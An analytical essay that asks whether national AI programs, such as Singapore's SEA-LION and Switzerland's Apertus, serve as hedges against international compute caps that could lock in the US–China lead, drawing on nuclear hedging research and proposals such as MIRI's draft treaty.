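# National AI programs as a hedge against compute caps that would fix today's ranking of states

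## Compute caps, halts and national AI programs

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on the AI chips that a country may hold. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree on such caps, or on a halt to the largest training runs, because they expect more powerful models to bring a risk of catastrophe. The United States leads in AI today, with China second and other countries far behind. Limits that hold all states roughly where they are could preserve that ranking for as long as the limits last. Several governments, including those of France and Singapore, are paying for their own AI models and data centers. Fear that a cap would keep them behind may be one of their reasons.

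### What a cap would count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text or other data, and its training compute is the total number of operations this takes. FLOPS, with a capital S, stands for floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a computer works.

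Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. They give 10²⁵ FLOP for a single run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. A cluster working flat out at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. (Real clusters run below their rated speed, so in practice it takes longer.)

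Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, passed that level some time ago. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By 2025, the largest machines had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of individual models and rates them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

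| Model | Country | Version | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have ruled out GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed Qwen3, which scored almost 20 points higher two years later with less than half the permitted compute. Grok 4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored two points higher. Compute is therefore a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

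### Why proposals limit compute and not capability

Caps target compute mostly because an inspector can find it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. Compute is detectable, since large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a state can refuse to sell someone chips, and it is quantifiable in FLOP.

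Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that a test for dangerous abilities finds only the dangers its designers thought of, and that a developer can run it only on a model that already exists. A compute threshold applies earlier, before potentially uncontrollable abilities appear.

One objection is that better algorithms will let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold will become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using broad capability tests to see how much performance a given amount of compute now yields. That is a reasonable fix, but it reintroduces capability testing, and states joining such a regime would be accepting a procedure for setting the threshold as much as the threshold itself.

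Proposals for limiting compute differ a good deal in what they restrict:

- A cap on training runs forbids any single run above a set number of FLOP.
- A quota on chips limits how many AI chips a country may hold, and so restricts its use of models as well as its training of them.
- A license system allows large runs, or the use of advanced chips, only with a regulator's permission.
- A conditional halt stops some AI development when an agreed condition comes about, or until one does.

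A treaty could combine them. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes hardware-enforced FLOP limits, chip licenses, a global chip registry and ceilings on chip production. The United States nearly imposed country quotas unilaterally. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have capped advanced chip exports to about 150 countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect.

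Compliance with a compute cap is hard to check, even though compute is quantifiable. Cloud companies already keep billing and power records that reveal large training runs, and Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data center cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when an operator tries to hide its training runs. An on-chip meter that counts operations would be a stronger check, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry the meter.

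### Who has the chips and the models

In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. The US share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which reports on the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, played only marginal roles in large AI clusters by May 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

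Part of the explanation is that few companies make the hardware. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. US export controls keep the best chips, and the machines for making them, from China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1% by 2028.

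The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in chips, though sources disagree about how narrow. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, every model to top the ECI since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an American model eight months older.

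Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot announced a new Kimi model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. That was a first reaction, written ten days before the planned release of the model's weights. By November the worry was that China might be falling behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and cited export controls among the causes.

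Some sources give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI writes that the distance between the top US and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gives that distance as 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gives about 3%. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in points can represent a good deal of time when scores rise quickly and bunch together near the top. Months are more useful for judging who would be ahead when a limit begins, and a lag of four to nine months is a fair summary of the 2026 evidence.

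Other countries hardly appear at this level. According to a chart by Poleg updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. France is the best-known exception. Mistral Medium 3, from the Paris company Mistral AI, scored 135 on the ECI in May 2025, roughly the same as an American model from October 2024 and about 12 points below the best American model available at the time.

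The others do have access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

### What a sovereign AI program is

A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to place AI models, computing power or data under national control. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) surveyed the early programs and found that governments justified them as ways to protect national languages and culture, attract investment, and avoid depending on foreign technology that a supplier might withdraw. The programs vary widely in form, cost and scale.

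The most ambitious approach is to train a model from scratch. Japan did this with Fugaku-LLM, on a Japanese supercomputer with Japanese processors. The United Arab Emirates did it with its Falcon models, on computers rented from Amazon. Singapore's government put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a project for the languages of Southeast Asia. Its first models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word). By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out the year the project began.

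Adapting an open model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, because the developer starts with parameters that someone else has paid to train and continues the training on local data. Taiwan built its TAIDE model this way from Meta's Llama, with a budget of $7.4 million, partly to give its citizens an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Singapore switched to this method for SEA-LION, basing the second version on Llama and a third on Google's Gemma. Chavez reports that the second version generally beat other open models in the region's languages. But an adapted model gets most of its general ability from the original, so its owner depends on some foreign company continuing to publish good open models.

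A government can also fund computing power and let others decide what to train. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer opened in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips. It cost about $100 million, with the state paying 15% and the Novo Nordisk Foundation the rest. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has since reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, about 11,000 times Gefion's. Newer projects are bigger. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" as a sales category for computing projects that foreign governments support or facilitate, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than states seem to own most of that hardware.

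Few of these programs are close to self-sufficient, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty". Its case studies describe France backing its own model developers and chip designers while buying from Nvidia and AMD, and India building models for Indian languages on American cloud services. The Chinese firm Zhipu markets "sovereign" AI infrastructure that foreign governments can host at home but that still relies on Chinese technology. Knowing which country a data center belongs to therefore reveals little about who could cut off its supply of chips or updates.

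### Which limits exist in December 2026

No international cap on training compute appears to be in force. When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, proposals for one were at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The slowdown discussed in September, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), depended on commitments from AI company leaders.

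Domestic rules that mention compute mostly use it to decide which developers have reporting and risk-management duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can continue training. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements. Ansari points out that none of the three set up an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report.

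Export controls restrict what a country can have. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of advanced AI chips to China above set levels of performance, and it tightened the rules a year later. The political scientist Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But smugglers get around them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The United States also imposed the controls without the agreement of the countries they target, and it can change them when it likes.

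Everything beyond this is a proposal, including caps built into chips, an international inspectorate and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. He models it on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and comparisons to the NPT are common in this debate.

The NPT, in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, while every other party promises never to acquire one. In exchange, it offers those other parties access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons, and many other states consider the promise of disarmament broken.

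A government that expects an AI agreement structured the same way might build a national model now to avoid entering the agreement in the lower class. Do states build models for that reason? Would the models help them if a cap came? What would the leading states have to offer for the others to accept limits without having a national model?

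## The hedging argument and its premises

In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, Mithun MK (2026) expressed the worry of the lower-ranked states in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. The column favored a pause, provided it was temporary and verifiable and had a fixed review date. But it also wanted India to insist on wider access to AI, public computing power and local-language systems, because otherwise "a pause would merely freeze the existing hierarchy."

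That remedy is diplomatic: India should open talks with the United States, China and other leading states, and help write the terms. The hedging argument takes the same worry and concludes that a state should start building before any terms exist. It rests on five premises:

1. A compute cap or halt is likely enough that a government should plan for it.
2. The limit would fix the ranking of states roughly as it stood when the limit began.
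3. A low rank would cost a state a great deal, and for a long time.
4. A program begun now would improve the state's position under the limit.
5. Governments do reason this way when they fund national AI programs.

If the first four premises hold, building a model may be sensible. The fifth is a claim about what governments think, and it can be true or false regardless of the other four. A ministry might fund a model because it fears a cap and get nothing for its money, or build one for other reasons and end up well placed by luck.

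### What counts as a hedge

To hedge is to give up something now to reduce the loss if a feared event happens later. International relations scholars use the word more loosely. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) report general agreement that hedging means dealing with risk, but much disagreement about the rest. Some scholars use the term for a small state's position between opposing a great power and siding with it. Others use it for trading with a country while keeping security arrangements to fall back on.

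Research on nuclear weapons defines hedging more tightly. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of the answer was that many governments had settled for a position between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, which he called nuclear hedging. *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, a later article that builds on his work, quotes the definition of hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The state must be able to make the weapons with its own technology, in anything from several weeks to a few years.

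*Iran's Nuclear Programme* defines hedging as "nuclear latency with intent", so having the technology is not enough to make a state a hedger. A large civil nuclear industry moves a country closer to a bomb whatever its leaders want, and researchers call this capacity latency. By the same standard, a country with many AI chips and good engineers has latent AI capability, but it is hedging against a cap only if its government keeps that capability partly because a cap might come.

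The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts nuclear hedgers by their circumstances, in a book that Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, reviews. A state without an acute security threat is a technical hedger. It develops useful technology, and its attitude to the weapon is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A threatened state with a formal guarantee from a great power is an insurance hedger, which would build if some particular event happened, such as the loss of the guarantee. Narang's main example is Japan. A threatened state with no guarantee and no agreement at home about the bomb is a hard hedger, which has the decision in front of it and has not made it. (If such a state does reach agreement at home, Narang expects it to go after the weapon.)

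A hedge against a compute cap looks most like insurance hedging, since it concerns one particular event. But while Japan can wait for the American guarantee to fail before building nuclear weapons, a state that fears a cap has to finish its work before the cap forbids it, or keep the means to break the rules afterward.

### Why states have hedged

Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. Ten acquired nuclear weapons, and another 17 had a weapons program at some point. Only five had purely civilian programs: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity drove states toward this technology. Energy needs generally did not, although governments often gave them as a reason.

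Even the short civilian list is debatable. According to War on the Rocks, Spain used its technology to signal to the United States that it would build nuclear weapons unless it got more protection. Japan and West Germany did much the same during the Cold War.

States hedge in large part to gain this kind of bargaining power. Levite thought the greatest appeal of hedging was that it deters attackers and gives a state leverage, especially over the United States. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways a state without a bomb can use the possibility of having one. It can threaten to build a weapon, threaten to build one and then use it in a delayed counterattack, or leave others unsure whether it already has one. In 1977, a Yugoslav general openly threatened to build a bomb, adding that whether his country would have to do so depended "least of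 all on Yugoslavia".

Scholars dispute how well this works. Fuhrmann places himself between those who dismiss latent deterrence and those who think it can replace actual weapons. According to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, latent deterrence requires a state both to have the sensitive technology and to visibly hold back from making weapons. Whitlark and Mehta suspect that the deterrent benefits are overstated, but they find that the United States is more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programs are in the open.

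More capability does not always bring more leverage, either. Tristan Volpe (2017) found that states trying to win concessions from Washington have a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear capability and too much. New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, on his later book, describes a trade-off between threatening to build a bomb and promising restraint. A state with almost no capability can't credibly make the threat, and a state on the verge of a bomb will struggle to credibly make the promise.

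This research may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, Whitlark and Mehta report that states hedged because they had enemies and doubted their protectors, and do not list fear of being locked into a treaty's lower class among the drivers. Second, hedging gives a state leverage only if other countries fear what it might build. The United States cared a great deal whether West Germany got a bomb, but it's far from clear that anyone would offer Singapore something to stop training language models. A middle power would have to get close enough to dangerous capabilities to worry the leading states, which is much harder than having a national model.

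### Building early, refusing to sign, and keeping a way out

A government that expects a cap has at least three ways to prepare, and they call for different things.

A state can build early, hoping that the agreement will include grandfathering, which would let those who already have large models or many chips keep them. The NPT did this for its five nuclear-armed members. Building early is worthless as a hedge if the agreement sets the same limit for everyone regardless of what they already have, or if its cutoff date falls before the program has produced anything.

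A state can refuse to sign without having its own AI model, but it must be willing to bear the consequences, which could be severe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, a state outside would be cut off from nearly all the world's advanced chips and models. Having its own model would help somewhat, but the state would still need chips to run it and would have to replace them as they wore out.

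The third course is to sign and keep the means to leave. Japan did this innocently, joining the NPT, accepting inspections and legally keeping a full nuclear fuel cycle with large stocks of plutonium. North Korea is the bad example, having signed in 1985, withdrawn in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Levite argued that the treaty itself encouraged some states to replace weapons development with hedging, because it let members enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes.

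An AI agreement could have the same weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China that begins in 2035 and ends in 2040. Compute keeps growing while the frontier stays fixed, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In one case, a follower is still six months behind but now has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

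No middle power has compute on that scale, but better algorithms could bring the way out within reach of smaller states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that if research on algorithms continued, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors would have to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year, or a factor of 81 over four years. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as chips. Under a treaty that did not restrict research, a state might do better to keep a few thousand chips and a good research team than to finish a model before the deadline.

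### Other reasons to build the same data center

A program that would hedge against a cap may exist for another purpose, most obviously to protect against a supplier cutting off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to one of the models to institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al. 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

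A cut-off and a cap call for different precautions. A state guarding against a cut-off needs an adequate AI system that nobody abroad can switch off. An open-weight model from another country, run on domestic computers, would be enough for many purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that kind of protection, along with negotiated guarantees of access and regional pooling, and consider frontier training out of reach for all but a handful of states. Under a cap, the same open-weight model would keep working, but it would not raise the state's rank or give it the right to train a better one.

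Some feared restrictions would be both a supplier's decision and a country quota. Carnegie Endowment (2026), for example, asks what India would do if a future US administration brought back the Biden-era thresholds on how many chips each country could import. Their return is less remote than it sounds, because the US Government Accountability Office has found that the withdrawal of the rule that set them is itself a rule, which the administration must submit to Congress before it formally takes effect. A government that stockpiled chips in case the thresholds returned would be hedging against a kind of cap, but one it had no chance to negotiate.

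Ordinary industrial policy is another motive for national AI programs. Many aim for investment and local-language models, which would be worth having even if nobody had ever proposed a cap. Status matters too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) interprets Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy partly as a signal that Canada is a peer in the global computing market. It also points out that AI companies have helped shape what governments want from sovereignty and have learned to sell it to them as a service, so a ministry that buys a "sovereign" cloud may be responding to effective marketing.

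### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to separate these motives. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a program, and let

- B be the program's value to the state without a cap, including its industrial benefits and its protection against a cut-off;
- C be its cost;
- p be the chance of a cap;
- q be the chance that, if a cap comes, the program improves the state's rank;
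- D be the value of the better rank.

The state builds if

B + p × q × D > C.

The program's value as a hedge against the cap is p × q × D. As a simplification, the model includes B in full whether or not a cap comes.

If B is greater than C, the state would build anyway, and the prospect of a cap is at most an extra reason. That prospect decides the matter only when B is below C and the hedge value makes up the difference. So a government can sincerely cite its fear of a cap even if that fear didn't change its decision.

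As an invented example, let B = 3, C = 4 and D = 100 in any unit of value, and let p = 0.2. Without the prospect of a cap, the program loses 1. If q = 0.1, the hedge is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which brings the total to 5. This is more than C, so the state builds. If q = 0.02, the hedge is worth 0.4 and the total is 3.4, which is less than C, so the state does not build. The table keeps B, C and D the same and varies p and q.

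| Chance of a cap (p) | Total if q = 0.1 | Total if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 (does not build) | 3.1 (does not build) |
| 0.2 | 5 (builds) | 3.4 (does not build) |
| 0.6 | 9 (builds) | 4.2 (builds) |

Rearranging the inequality, the state is indifferent when the chance of a cap is p = (C − B) / (q × D). This is 10% when q = 0.1 and 50% when q = 0.02. A government that thinks its program would probably do little for its rank needs to be quite sure that a cap is coming.

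The middle column shows how talk of a cap could speed up building. Suppose a government puts the chance of a cap at 5% and does not build. Then the heads of the leading AI companies call for a slowdown, and the American and Chinese presidents put the subject on their agenda. The government raises its estimate to 20% and starts building, although nobody has agreed to anything. If enough governments respond this way, a campaign to limit AI development will increase it, at least for a while. States that already meant to build may also hurry, to have something built before a cutoff date.

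However, q depends on time. News that makes a cap more likely may also make it look nearer, and a program that starts late has less chance of changing anything before the cap begins. If talk of a cap raises p from 0.05 to 0.2 but cuts q from 0.1 to 0.02, the hedge value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the state has slightly less reason to build than before. Talk of a distant cap should therefore do more to encourage building than talk of one next year, except in states that are nearly ready.

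The Baruch Plan shows why it matters whether B exceeds C. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one scholar's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Fear of a frozen ranking helps to explain why Stalin refused to sign, but it does much less to explain why he built the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949. Fuhrmann quotes him demanding the bomb from his scientists after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, before the plan existed, so for him B was far above C.

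The model also compares building only with doing nothing, which makes the program look better than it should. A government could spend the same money on something else that would help under a cap. Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage at a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, such as a component that chipmakers can't do without, is valuable in almost every future they consider. If such leverage would do more for a state's rank than a national model would, building the model is a mistake even when the inequality holds.

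### What would test the premises

**The chance of a cap.** The best evidence for premise 1 would be a draft text under negotiation by both Washington and Beijing, or joint work on verification. The 2025 draft treaty described above conceded that, as of mid-2025, neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. There has been some movement since then. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI was at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) reported that in December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would support a complete pause, but only under a verifiable global agreement that included China. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* is more pessimistic.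 It argues that geopolitics is dismantling even the modest option of a conditional slowdown among the few countries and companies able to build the most capable systems.

p seems to have risen but still be well below one half. That doesn't settle much, because the break-even point in the example can be 10% or 50%.

**Whether the limit would fix the ranking.** Premise 2 depends on what actual proposals count, whether they exempt existing models and chips, and how they end. Some caps would give trailing states room to catch up. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* calls for a global cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, set high enough for India to do so.

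**The harm of a low rank.** Many writers assert premise 3. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that countries with more control over their AI will hold a strategic advantage over those with less, and Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) warns that without intervention the divide could become structural inequality. A better test would measure the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy and colleagues' term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives, and check whether countries that lack the best systems lose income or security as a result.

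Measured this way, D is probably largest when the frontier moves fast and nobody can copy it. An effective halt would stop the frontier from moving, and open-weight models, which are only months behind, would have time to catch up if the rules allowed it. So the more complete the halt, the less a low rank might disadvantage a state while the halt lasts.

The danger is greater if the leaders keep advancing under looser rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a bargain in which lagging states let the leaders continue if they promise not to develop technologies that would undermine nuclear deterrents. By the time some unforeseen technology appeared, the lagging states could be at a massive disadvantage and have little left to bargain with.

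**Whether a program would help.** Premise 4 can be tested by comparing similar states with and without national programs. If those with programs got better terms in chip deals, or seats in negotiations that the others did not, q is above zero. Whitlark and Mehta's finding about American cooperation with open latent states is evidence of this type from the nuclear case. It would also help to check whether the programs themselves made the difference, since states that can afford them tend to be richer and better connected.

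Premise 5, which concerns what governments are thinking, is the easiest to believe on thin evidence. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) reviewed decades of intelligence estimates and academic studies and found that analysts had repeatedly seen an intention to build nuclear weapons where there was little or none, partly because they hadn't seriously considered other motives. Someone who already believes the hedging argument could similarly mistake every new data center for evidence of hedging.

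*Iran's Nuclear Programme* looks for evidence of hedging in the technical program, in what leaders tell their own public, and in what diplomats tell other countries. For AI, the technical evidence would be decisions that make sense only if a cap is coming, such as buying far more chips than the country can use or sizing a training run to pass a proposed threshold. Political speeches and budget documents would mention treaties and caps, not just dependence on foreign suppliers, which is the concern in NDTV's account of India's reasoning at its 2026 AI summit. Diplomats would ask for late cutoff dates and exemptions for existing programs.

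The order of events in 2026 is another test. The American cut-off came in June, and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown came around September. A government that announced a program in July was probably reacting to the cut-off. One that did nothing until October and then moved quickly would more likely be hedging against a cap, although it might just have a slow budget process. The test should also include governments that fear a cap but have built nothing, which a study of only countries with national AI models would miss. Shaw criticizes Narang's book for a similar omission, since it leaves out the states that never seriously considered nuclear weapons, which are most of the world's states.

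## Which caps would fix the ranking of states

A cap can set the same limit for every state, hold states to different limits in a fixed ratio, or license a few states to work above some level. Any of these can include grandfathering. Whether a cap freezes the ranking depends a good deal on which type a treaty uses, but also on whether the limit is above or below what the leading states have already built.

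One proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the largest run known to Epoch AI. Another would set the limit at 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of that run.

### A limit below the frontier

The lower figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

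The draft bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Developers may keep using existing models, including the largest, but the draft treats any further training of them as "post-training" and limits it to 10²³ FLOP. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many have open weights, and MIRI accepts that nobody could stop people from using those.

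The rules on chips follow from the rules on training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and inspected facility within 120 days. MIRI chose that size because 16 H100s, working at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would need years to break the ban. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run old models.

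The provisions described so far treat all parties alike, so an American company and a Swiss university would face the same 10²⁴ threshold. But the draft gives the United States and China more control over the system. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. Other parties may suggest amendments, but these need the council members' agreement to take effect. Either council member can also veto decisions of the technical body that adjusts the thresholds and grants exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

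These powers extend to individual projects. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP. The developer must report its training code and data, under safeguards against copying. The technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, and no other party has a right to this information. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory.

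Staying outside would be worse. Members would by default refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines to make them, and MIRI suggests they could also cut off cloud computing and access to models. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if it seemed to be developing superintelligence. The draft would not let any state keep an equivalent of the plutonium stock that Japan could keep as a member of the NPT.

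MIRI does allow for the council to expand to other powers, and its commentary mentions states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". MIRI expects the parties to negotiate membership according to the strength of their positions when talks begin. That gives the hedging argument some support, since a national AI program might strengthen a state's position. ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, looks like a more obvious source of specific leverage.

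### A limit above the frontier

Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wants a limit of 10²⁸ FLOP for ten years, along with a shared laboratory. He calls it an "inverse" NPT because in practice it would restrain only the leaders, since nobody else is close to 10²⁸ FLOP.

It is uncertain how soon a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would restrain even the leaders. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is still Grok 4, from July 2025, and the compute used for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the leaders would reach the cap around May 2027. But GPT-5, a later and stronger model, is estimated to have used only about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, so the leaders may take longer to reach the cap than the trend suggests.

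Under a cap like this, the ranking depends on how fast each state climbs. If a state's largest run uses x FLOP and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a cap of L after

t = ln(L / x) / ln(g) years.

The leaders reach the cap first and then cannot increase the size of their training runs. The other states catch up on that measure if t is shorter than the life of the cap. When L is below what the leaders have already used, as in MIRI's draft, no value of g lets the others catch up, because the law forbids anyone to repeat training runs that large.

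### Where national models would stand

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token makes it possible to place national models against both limits. Apertus, a fully open model from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center, is a good test. Its developers present it as a step toward "sovereign AI infrastructure" in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of its latest version. The model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, describes a version with 70 billion parameters trained from scratch, and EPFL's *Apertus* gives the training data as 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

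6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table compares Apertus with the largest of Singapore's first SEA-LION models, Metabrain from the Saudi state oil company Aramco, and the privately developed Mistral Large 2. The figures for the last two are Epoch AI's own estimates, which it rates as low-precision.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's 10²⁴ limit | Growth needed to reach 10²⁸ |
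|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (7 billion parameters) | Singapore | 4.1 × 10²² | 0.04 | 240,000-fold |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 1,600-fold |
| Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 900-fold |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 480-fold |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 20-fold |

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and France from training another model as large as the ones they have. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have only about 11 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Apertus. Singapore could train another SEA-LION, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, but only after an American and a Chinese inspector had approved it.

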